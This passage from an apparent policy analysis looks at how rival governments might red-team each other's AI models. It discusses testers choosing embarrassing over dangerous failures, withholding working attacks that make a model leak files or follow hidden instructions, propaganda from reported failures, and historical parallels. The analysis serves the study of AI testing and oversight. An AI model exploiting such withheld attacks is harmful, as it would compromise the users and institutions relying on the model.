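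It is hard to know how often short sellers' allegations are true. Many never reach a court or a regulator, and a fall in the share price proves little because the report itself can cause it. Even an official ruling may not settle the matter. In 2012 the American short seller Andrew Left claimed that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent and had falsified its accounts. A Hong Kong tribunal ruled in 2016 that his report was false or misleading and later barred him from trading there for five years. In 2024 Chinese regulators found that Evergrande's main subsidiary had inflated its revenue by about $78 billion in 2019 and 2020. A researcher would have counted Left's report as wrong in 2016 and might count it as right today, although false accounts in 2019 don't prove that the 2012 accounts were false.

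The comparison therefore supports the claim that people who benefit from bad news will work hard to find it, but it doesn't provide a success rate that applies to a state's red team. Short sellers also lose money if they are wrong and the share price rises, while a government loses little if it is wrong about a rival's model.

### Embarrassing failures and dangerous ones

A rival benefits most from results that make headlines or support its existing complaints, so even a diligent one may not look for the failures that matter most. A model that recites government slogans makes a better news story than one that occasionally mishandles a password, although the second fault may do more damage.

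Official priorities already show some of this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing office, to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI later measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in four languages. Censorship is a real fault that a buyer may well want to know about, but it is far less dangerous than help with a weapon.

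Suppose a rival team can make 5,000 attempts and uses 4,500 of them to look for politically embarrassing failures. That leaves 500 to look for a dangerous failure that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding. The team's chance of finding it is then 39%, compared with 99% if it had used all 5,000 attempts. The rival has made ten times as many attempts as a friendly tester who used 500 to look for the same dangerous failure, but is no more likely to find it.

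The aims of finding dangerous failures and finding embarrassing ones sometimes coincide, since a working nerve-agent recipe would be both dangerous and deeply embarrassing. An agreement could also specify which dangers the rival's testers must test for. Making them report the tests that found no problem would be harder, because a rival has little reason to publish those results.

### Keeping an attack for later use

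A tester that finds a working attack may prefer to use it rather than report it. If a rival's banks or ministries rely on a model, a way to make it leak files or follow hidden instructions could be more useful to an intelligence agency than any public report. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who argued that Washington would lose by cutting itself off from China's work in AI. She suggested that talks help Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit it". She was speaking about dialogue in general, but a Chinese host could reasonably ask whether American red-teamers would have the same purpose.

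Governments already make this choice with ordinary software. When an American agency discovers a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in spying and law enforcement. The White House published the rules for this review, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017, and they favour disclosure. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had earlier decided to keep. It did not publish how many it still held.

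Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm if others learn how to exploit it. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many computers still lacked it in May. Other attackers then used the tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals.

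China's approach starts earlier in the process. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also forbids people to deliberately exaggerate a flaw's danger or to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had told the American foundation behind Log4j about the flaw.

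The American process covers flaws that the government holds. Under the Chinese rule, the state also learns of flaws that private companies find, often before they are fixed. Neither system proves that a state will use a particular flaw, but neither guarantees that visiting experts will tell their host everything. Both were designed for purposes other than AI red-teaming, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as a software vulnerability under them.

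The incentive to withhold an attack also depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model can often block an attack soon after hearing about it, so a tester that wants to keep using the attack must keep it secret. A tester of an open-weight model can publish the attack and still use it against anyone who keeps running the old copy. Other things being equal, Chinese testers of closed American models would have more reason to hide a working attack than American testers of open-weight Chinese models.

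### The limits on CAISI's publications

Governments can also stop their own testers from publishing. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing information on content manipulation by Chinese models, and that it had been blocked from publishing its model assessments more generally (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

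The evidence for a general block goes back to a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June that relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it as saying that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* later stated that the administration had stopped the reports in June, and two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing models.

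The complaint came from both parties. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible and praised its public work on the weaknesses of Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But his letter doesn't independently confirm the block, because he relied on the same Journal article.

If there was a block, it had exceptions. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a newer Moonshot model. Khanna himself quoted from the assessment.

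The claim about content manipulation is harder to check. Khanna's source is a South China Morning Post article of 21 July. *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of the article by UDLAP Observatorio Global, covers its account of the narrowing gap between the two countries but does not mention CAISI. CAISI's own publications offer some support for the claim, because they report censorship scores for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking but not for the later Kimi K3. However, the Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber capabilities. CAISI may have measured censorship and withheld the scores, or it may never have run the test.

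Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but the department is not known to have replied publicly. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

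None of this shows that Washington hid a result to protect its talks with Beijing. The Journal linked the pause to fears that criminals or terrorists could misuse powerful models, and secrecy can be sensible if a report would teach people how to carry out an attack. But the June order moves decisions about publication closer to the intelligence agencies. Budd's letter describes a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, in which the director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If officials used the same process for Chinese models, an agency that might want to exploit a flaw would help decide whether the developer was told about it.

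## The propaganda value of a reported failure

A government seeking propaganda wants to publish as soon as it has a result that will impress people, unlike one that keeps its testers quiet.

Most people who hear that a rival state's AI model has failed badly can't test the model themselves. The accusing government benefits as soon as the claim is published, because readers start to think worse of its rival. Any later refutation will usually reach fewer people, because a correction is duller news than an accusation.

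Suppose five million people believe an accusation, and three months later a complete refutation reaches a tenth of them. Even if everyone it reaches changes their mind, 4.5 million people still believe the accusation. The accuser can therefore benefit even if it knows from the start that the accusation will be refuted. If a foreign health ministry chose its AI supplier during those three months, even a refutation that reached everybody would be too late to affect the contract.

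A real failure makes good propaganda and is safer to report than a false one because nobody can refute it. A government is tempted to exaggerate or fabricate when the real results are dull. The harm it suffers if caught depends on the audience. Specialists check claims, remember the false ones and advise foreign ministries, so a government that wants them to believe its next report has to be careful. But if the government controls the press, its own citizens may never hear the refutation. False claims are therefore most tempting when the audience is at home or already dislikes the host.

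This motive affects how a report is written as well as whether it is true. A single frightening conversation makes better propaganda than a success rate because readers can picture the conversation and repeat it. Words such as "weapon", or "backdoor" in the Chinese warning about Claude Code, are useful because many readers understand them in an alarming sense, while the accuser can defend them in a looser one. American officials have similar opportunities. In 2025, the US Commerce Secretary used his department's tests of DeepSeek to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

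Timing also affects the propaganda value of a report. After an accusation, the host needs to identify the model version, search its logs and repeat the attack, which may take two weeks. If the tester publishes without warning, the first news stories will report that the host had no answer. With a month's notice, the host's reply can appear in the same story as the accusation.

Honest testers also use striking examples, and they may publish quickly if people are in danger, so these features don't prove that a report is propaganda. But they give a third party reason to ask how often the failure occurs, how the report defines any frightening word it uses, and when the host first heard about the problem.

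### The germ-warfare accusation of 1952

In 1951, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister claimed that American forces had used biological weapons the previous winter. In early 1952 North Korea, China and the Soviet Union began a much larger campaign of accusations (Leitenberg, 2019). The three governments persuaded a commission of scientists to endorse the charge, which American officials repeatedly denied.

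The accusation was not absurd, since the United States had a biological weapons programme. After the Second World War it had also shielded Japanese army scientists from prosecution in exchange for data from their germ-warfare research, which included experiments on prisoners in China. Chinese officials knew that Japan had used biological weapons against their country, so they had good reason to watch for them.

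*The Bacteriological War of 1952 is a False Alarm* (Wu, 1997), a memoir by the head of the Chinese army's health division in Korea, Wu Zhili, describes how the affair began. On 29 January 1952 the 42nd Army telegraphed Wu that American planes had flown over its positions the day before and that soldiers had then found insects on the snow in their trenches. The army sent him 23 fleas and a total of 33 flies and spider-like creatures. His laboratory tried to grow bacteria from them and found nothing that causes disease.

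Wu and his colleagues thought that flies could not survive on snow. They had also read foreign press reports that Shiro Ishii, the head of Japan's wartime germ programme, had visited the Korean front. Leaders in Beijing concluded that the Americans were waging germ warfare. Wu later learned that the "fleas" were springtails, tiny creatures that appear naturally on winter snow. They are common enough in Korea to have their own name.

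Chinese and North Korean officials then reported infected insects, feathers and voles, as well as a couple who had died of cholera after eating clams found on a hillside. They also obtained confessions from captured American airmen. Truthout, an American news site whose article defends the accusation, counts 19 confessions, including one by the highest-ranking officer to confess, Marine colonel Frank Schwable.

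Some of the confessions contained precise details. Lieutenant Kenneth Enoch wrote that a superior had told him to drop germ bombs from no higher than 500 feet, at no more than 200 miles per hour. *After cover-ups, truth out on US germ warfare* (Zhao, 2022), a China Daily article that still treats the accusation as true, reports that he called his confession "absolutely false" once he was back in the United States. Other airmen also withdrew their statements after their release and described how their captors had forced them to confess. Defenders of the accusation point out that the airmen were then under the authority of the American military, which could punish them. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the retractions, but a prisoner of war is under much greater pressure. The details about altitude and speed don't prove that Enoch's confession was true, since an interrogator could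 have supplied them.

The accusation was useful both abroad and at home. In France, the communist press called General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded the American-led forces in Korea, "Ridgway the plague". Communists marched against him in Paris in May 1952, and two people died in the unrest. In China, Mao Zedong used the accusation to promote public hygiene. Mao (1952), *An Inscription on Smashing the Enemy's Germ Warfare*, urged people to improve sanitation, reduce disease and "smash the enemy's bacteriological warfare". The sanitation campaign may have saved lives whether or not the accusation was true.

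### The Red Cross and the Needham commission

In March 1952 the United States asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. China and North Korea did not let it in, and in July the Soviet Union vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that called for a Red Cross inquiry. The accusing governments dismissed the organisation as biased.

Instead, the World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed international body, organised an International Scientific Commission. Its best-known member was Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist and historian of Chinese science. The other five came from Sweden, France, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union. The commission spent the summer of 1952 in China and North Korea. Its report of several hundred pages concluded that the United States had used biological weapons against both countries.

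China and North Korea admitted one group of foreigners and refused another, so secrecy can't fully explain the refusal, even though a country at war may have good military reasons to keep foreigners away from its front. If they were confident of their evidence, a group with no ties to either side would have been more useful to them, because its endorsement would have convinced more people.

### The Soviet documents and Wu's memoir

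In 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun and the Cold War International History Project, an American research programme, published twelve documents that appeared to come from a Soviet archive. Eleven date from April to June 1953, soon after Stalin's death. In one, dated 2 May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao that the accusations "were fictitious" and that the Soviet government had been misled, according to the Wilson Center, which houses the project.

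In other documents from the set, Soviet advisers in North Korea reported that officials had prepared false areas of infection and obtained plague and cholera bacteria. One adviser had proposed infecting prisoners who had been sentenced to death. Other advisers set off explosions near where the visiting specialists were staying, to unsettle them and hurry them along.

If the documents are genuine, the Soviet leaders knew by May 1953 that the charge was false, but they told only their allies, and the public did not find out for another 45 years. China Daily repeated the charge as fact as late as 2022.

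Someone copied the documents by hand in the Russian Presidential Archive and typed them up later. Outside historians therefore had no originals or even photocopies to examine, which is a serious weakness. Weathersby and Leitenberg, who wrote the commentaries for the 1998 publication, still thought the documents were genuine.

The historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, who consider the germ-warfare charge credible, disagreed. In *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'* they objected that the material came from an unidentified source through a right-wing newspaper. They also argued that it mainly concerns a power struggle in Moscow after Stalin died. The second objection is a good one, because an official who wanted to ruin a rival could have accused him of falsifying evidence even if the rival had falsified nothing. In a later reply, *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*,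 they said that Leitenberg had softened his conclusions and now accepted that some questions were open.

The evidence has since become stronger. In *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, Leitenberg (2016) called the affair "a grand piece of political theater" and reproduced two more documents that he believed authenticated the Soviet ones.

Wu's memoir had appeared three years earlier in the Chinese magazine Yanhuang Chunqiu, after his death. It is probably the best single piece of evidence against the accusation. Wu had led the medical response, had access to the first samples, and had nothing obvious to gain by contradicting his own government. But he wrote 45 years after the events and made at least one mistake, placing Ridgway's arrival in Europe at the end of 1952 instead of in May.

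Wu's account also differs from that of the Soviet advisers. He described a false alarm that China's leaders believed at least at first, and he did not admit to a fraud. Both accounts could be true if officials honestly mistook the first insects for evidence of an attack, then fabricated stronger evidence after the charge drew international attention.

Some Chinese military historians have also softened the allegation slightly. The summary of *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* describes two publications in which Qu Aiguo, a senior colonel, discussed the Soviet documents. He no longer wrote that the United States had used biological weapons, but made the much weaker claim that one "cannot deny" it had.

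Others still defend the original charge. Age of Transformation, a website that published a reply to Wu's memoir, maintains that American denials have become less convincing. *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* objects that the Wilson Center, an American institution, supported Leitenberg's research. That support is a reason to ask for the original documents, but it doesn't explain why Wu, a Chinese officer, reached the same conclusion as Leitenberg about the Americans.

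The accusation was almost certainly false, but how much of the evidence officials staged is less certain, because the most detailed descriptions of the staging come from the hand-copied documents.

### Why the scientists believed it

The commission's members were qualified scientists and may have reasoned well about the evidence, but their hosts had selected it. Chinese and North Korean staff had collected the insects and animals, usually months before the commission arrived, and had done most of the laboratory work. The hosts also chose the sites and the local witnesses. The commission interviewed four American airmen, all prisoners of the governments making the accusation.

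Expertise was little help in tracing the source of an infection. A bacteriologist can identify plague bacteria in a dead vole, but can't tell from the vole whether it caught plague naturally, came from an American bomb or was injected in a local laboratory. Plague already occurred naturally in north-eastern China. The six signatures also added less credibility than they seemed to, because all six scientists relied on the same samples and witnesses, so one false sample could mislead them all.

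Needham acknowledged that the commission had taken the word of the Chinese scientists. His trust was understandable, since he had spent much of the Second World War helping scientists in China and knew some of them personally. He accepted that they could in theory have taken part in a patriotic conspiracy, but he didn't believe it. If Wu was right, however, some of those scientists may have been sincerely mistaken rather than conspiring.

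A rival state could mislead an expert panel about an AI model in much the same way. Suppose its testers run 10,000 attempts and give the panel the 40 worst transcripts. A chemist on the panel can say whether the recipes would work, but not how often the model produces them or whether the testers gave it unusual instructions first. The panel would learn more if it drew its own random sample from the full logs, and more still if it ran some of the attempts itself.

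### Rerunning the test

Outsiders who know the prompts and settings can rerun an attack on an open-weight model, perhaps within days. A false claim about such a model is therefore much riskier for the accuser than the germ-warfare charge was in the Korean War, because nobody could repeat the night of 28 January 1952 to see whether insects fell from the planes.

Replication is a weaker check on false reports if the tester attacked altered weights that it hasn't shared, or if the developer of a closed model has since fixed the flaw. In either case, a failed replication doesn't prove that the tester lied.

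The developer of a closed AI model is also better placed to answer an accusation than the United States was in Korea. There, the accusers held the territory, the samples and the prisoners, so the United States had almost nothing to examine. The developer can use its own logs to reply, although a third party may then have to choose between two conflicting records.

Replication doesn't remove the propaganda motive either, because even a check that takes only three days comes after the first headlines. But it gives specialists and journalists something firm to cite, which they didn't have in 1952.

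### Chen Yixin's warning about two American models

A government can also make propaganda about a rival's AI without testing it. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in China Cyberspace, the journal of the country's internet regulator. The article listed six risks from AI. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, under the second risk, changes in cyber attack and defence.

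HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* closely follows the original Chinese wording of the passage. Chen treats the two models as signs of a new stage in which AI makes finding network flaws and developing malware much more efficient. He adds that AI has greatly lowered the skill and money needed for a cyberattack, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). The published accounts of the article mention no Chinese test of either model. The article is therefore a warning rather than a finding, and readers can check it against what the two developers had already published.

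Chen's claims about cost and skill were almost the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws had "all dropped dramatically". The company said its model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread.

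The technical evidence for the new stage also comes from Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked two of the company's models to write programs that exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

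GPT-5.5-Cyber is a weaker example of a leap in ability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the first preview was not intended to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI mainly trained it to refuse fewer security requests and offered it only to vetted defenders. Chen's choice is still defensible, because a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) considered the model roughly equal to Mythos, and a model that refuses less is easier to use as a weapon if the wrong person gets access.

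Chen mostly repeated what the American companies had said publicly, with two small exaggerations. He mentioned the development of malicious software, while the companies' announcements concentrate on finding flaws and writing exploits. He also wrote that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "fully automated attack and defense", although the published results cover parts of an attack more clearly than whole campaigns. Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by September, but that nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

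A third party that treated Chen's warning as independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims would be counting those claims twice. Some of the claims were also hard to check in April, because more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted this and published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports, which are short codes calculated from the documents that let readers confirm later that nobody has altered them. Anthropic sells access to its models and gains if customers think they are powerful, although a company that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulation.

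The article's propaganda value comes more from Chen's choice of facts than from false claims. The passage HK01 reproduces doesn't mention that both companies had restricted access to the models and meant them for defence. Chen also left out China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Elsewhere in the article, he attacked foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an international public good that should help poorer countries.

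Mentioning the restrictions might not have reassured his readers anyway. Most of Anthropic's launch partners were American companies, and Anthropic argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, had told Global Times that China needed its own Mythos to find its flaws before others did. A Chinese official could sincerely see a threat in a model that only American firms and their partners may use.

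Chen seems to have written largely for officials at home. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* says he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and rivalry with other countries. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he called for more party control over AI and stricter government supervision. His article opens by describing AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, according to Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). An American danger helps justify tighter control in China, and it is more persuasive because the Americans described it first.

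Some foreign coverage made the warning sound stronger. Chen wrote that AI technology was creating the risk and cited the two models to show how far it had advanced. Stan's headline has Chen naming the models themselves as "a cyber threat", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an accusation that someone had used them against China. Anthropic can correct that impression, but it can't dispute most of what Chen wrote without contradicting its own announcement. A developer that wants to give its rivals less material could publish less about the dangers of its models, but then its customers and government would also know less about them.

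## Failures as bargaining leverage and as an excuse for noncompliance

A government uses an accusation as leverage when it offers to drop the accusation in return for a concession, and as an excuse when it cites the accusation to justify conduct that others would otherwise blame it for, such as breaking an agreement. Chen Yixin's article contained no demands of Washington and no justification for breaking an agreement, but other accusations serve one of these purposes.

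A state can use an alleged AI model failure as bargaining leverage only if the allegation can be resolved, because the accused state makes concessions to resolve it. A state that uses the allegation to excuse its own noncompliance needs it to stay unresolved, since the excuse ends when the allegation does.

### What each motive predicts

Suppose a charge against an AI model costs its developer $10 billion in sales. If the accuser has published little evidence, withdrawing the charge might restore $9 billion, and the developer's government might give up something worth nearly as much in return. If the accuser has already published alarming transcripts, customers will remember them, and withdrawal might restore only $2 billion. An accuser that wants leverage therefore has an incentive to hint at its evidence but withhold most of it. It also needs a measure it can end, such as a ban or an investigation.

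The accuser may gain from the charge too. If a ban on the foreign model is worth $12 billion to the accuser's own AI industry, no deal is possible, because the host would pay at most $9 billion to end the ban.

A charge of model failure can excuse noncompliance only until someone disproves it. Suppose a government wants to do eighteen months of work that an agreement forbids. If the host can disprove the charge in two months, the government has no excuse for the other sixteen. It will therefore prefer a charge that nobody can settle quickly, such as one about hidden functions or the developer's intentions. It can still publish plenty of alarming evidence, as long as none of it allows a decisive check.

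The timing should differ as well. A charge meant as leverage should appear before a negotiation and stop after a deal. One meant as an excuse should appear when the accuser is ready to start the forbidden work, or when somebody is about to expose work already under way, and it should continue even if relations improve.

An accuser that wants leverage will let the host answer, preferably in private, where the accuser can accept the answer in exchange for something. An accuser that wants an excuse will refuse to hear the answer, set impossible conditions, or replace the charge with a new one.

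Sincere accusers can look like insincere ones. They may raise a danger just before a summit because leaders can discuss it there, or withhold evidence to protect their sources. But a sincere accuser should be able to say in advance what would satisfy it, and should drop the charge once it gets that, without asking for more.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, according to the English version of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China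 Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

The regulator did not name the experts, and its statement described no test of an H20. It told Nvidia to submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), so Nvidia had to show that the chip lacked a function nobody had described. The claim was not a red-team finding, since it concerned a chip rather than a model and nobody had reported a failure under stated conditions.

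Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such functions would be a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good reason for a chip maker not to want a backdoor, but it gave outsiders no way to check whether the H20 had one.

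The regulator was right about the lawmakers. In May 2025 two members of Congress had introduced a bill to require security mechanisms in advanced chips to detect smuggling, although it had not progressed. The claim about Nvidia's technology also had some basis. In December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. But installation would be optional, and the software would be available first for the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Neither the bill nor the software shows that the H20 contained a secret tracker or an off switch.

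The timing of the summons suggests leverage. As the newsletter writer Chen (2025) pointed out in *For Nvidia*, it came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales. A summons is also easy to negotiate over. Geopolitechs explains that it is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, so the regulator could escalate or drop the matter. After the same regulator failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a 2023 security review, some Chinese companies had to stop using Micron's chips, and the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader raised the matter with Beijing.

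However, the outcome doesn't look much like leverage. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) states that Nvidia sold no H20s after the ban ended. That may be a slight overstatement, but sales were at most a tiny fraction of the $12–15 billion the chip earned in 2024.

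In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, China's market regulator made a second charge against Nvidia, issuing a preliminary finding that the company had broken conditions attached to its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (Kahn, 2025) reports that analysts saw this as an attempt to gain leverage. China promised in the trade deal that followed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including the antitrust cases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The White House summary does not mention the alleged backdoors.

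The deal did not bring Chinese customers back. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a stronger chip, the H200, but by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought any. Brookings suggests that Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry and feared that Washington would change its rules again. If so, this resembles the $12 billion ban, because China valued keeping Nvidia out more than anything Washington was offering.

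Chinese regulators may also have discouraged purchases of NVIDIA's AI chips because they felt insulted. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that they took offense when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best chip.

On balance, the backdoor charge against Nvidia served more as an excuse for favouring Chinese chips than as bargaining leverage. Chinese officials may also have believed it, because American lawmakers were openly proposing to track chips like Nvidia's. The regulator is not known to have published a finding for or against the company.

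### The American advisory on distillation

The United States accused Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation concerns how companies obtained training data, so it isn't a red-team finding either.

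The agencies gave far more detail than the Chinese regulator had, listing the American models that each company had used and the abilities it had copied. But some details can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Three of the twelve came out after that period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Most of the others came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, so the agencies may have meant the updates and given the wrong end date.

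The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. Using that model doesn't fit the agencies' description of extracting "restricted proprietary" capabilities. These mistakes are a good reason to ask for the logs behind the lists, though they don't refute the main charge.

The main charge is probably broadly true. Anthropic had already reported that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. But if the agencies relied on Anthropic's logs, their advisory isn't independent confirmation. Their claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, rather than a supplement, is harder to establish, because investigators can learn from logs how much data a company collected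 but not how much of its model's ability came from that data.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, Associated Press (2026) reported. It said that distillation was common practice, including in America, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had made a fuller case earlier, when American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. It argued then that Chinese models came out too soon after their American rivals for distillation to explain them, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

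That argument has some merit for Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic published Fable 5's safety report on 9 June. That may be enough time to improve a nearly finished model with another model's answers, but not to build one from them. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Even if they had, that would not settle whether the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use. Many Chinese developers also publish their models under licences that allow others to build on them.

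Bessent, who was also negotiating with China on trade, gave the clearest sign that the distillation charge could be used as leverage. He wrote that sanctions and export restrictions on the companies "will be on the table" if distillation crossed the line into theft. Washington could trade away a threat of sanctions much more easily than a published advisory. But Xinhua's list of what the two sides agreed later that month does not mention distillation, and there is no public evidence that either side offered to trade the charge for anything.

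An earlier American charge also came shortly before a summit. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House made the charge in an April memo, a month before Trump travelled to Beijing to seek economic concessions. But Trump and Xi met three times between 1 April and 19 November 2026, and 90 of those 233 days fell in the 30 days before a meeting. A charge made on a random day would therefore have a 39% chance of looking suspiciously timed, and two such charges would both look that way about 15% of the time. The chance is higher if a critic picks the two that fit from a longer list. Timing alone doesn't prove a motive, and the agencies had another plausible reason to publish, since their advisory also told American companies how to detect and resist distillation.

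### The missile dispute that ended the INF Treaty

The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty involved an agreement that one side accused the other of breaking, unlike the cases of Nvidia's chips and distillation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, and Russia later took over the Soviet obligations. It banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after which each side had to rely mainly on its own intelligence.

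In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017, although it said it had privately given Russian officials details, including the coordinates of tests. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let either side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

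Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After Washington published the name, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was legal. On 23 January 2019, the Russian military showed journalists and foreign military attachés the missile's launch container and launcher near Moscow, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies did not attend. The display could not have confirmed the range, which depends on the engine and fuel inside the missile. Washington wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and let others verify that it had done so.

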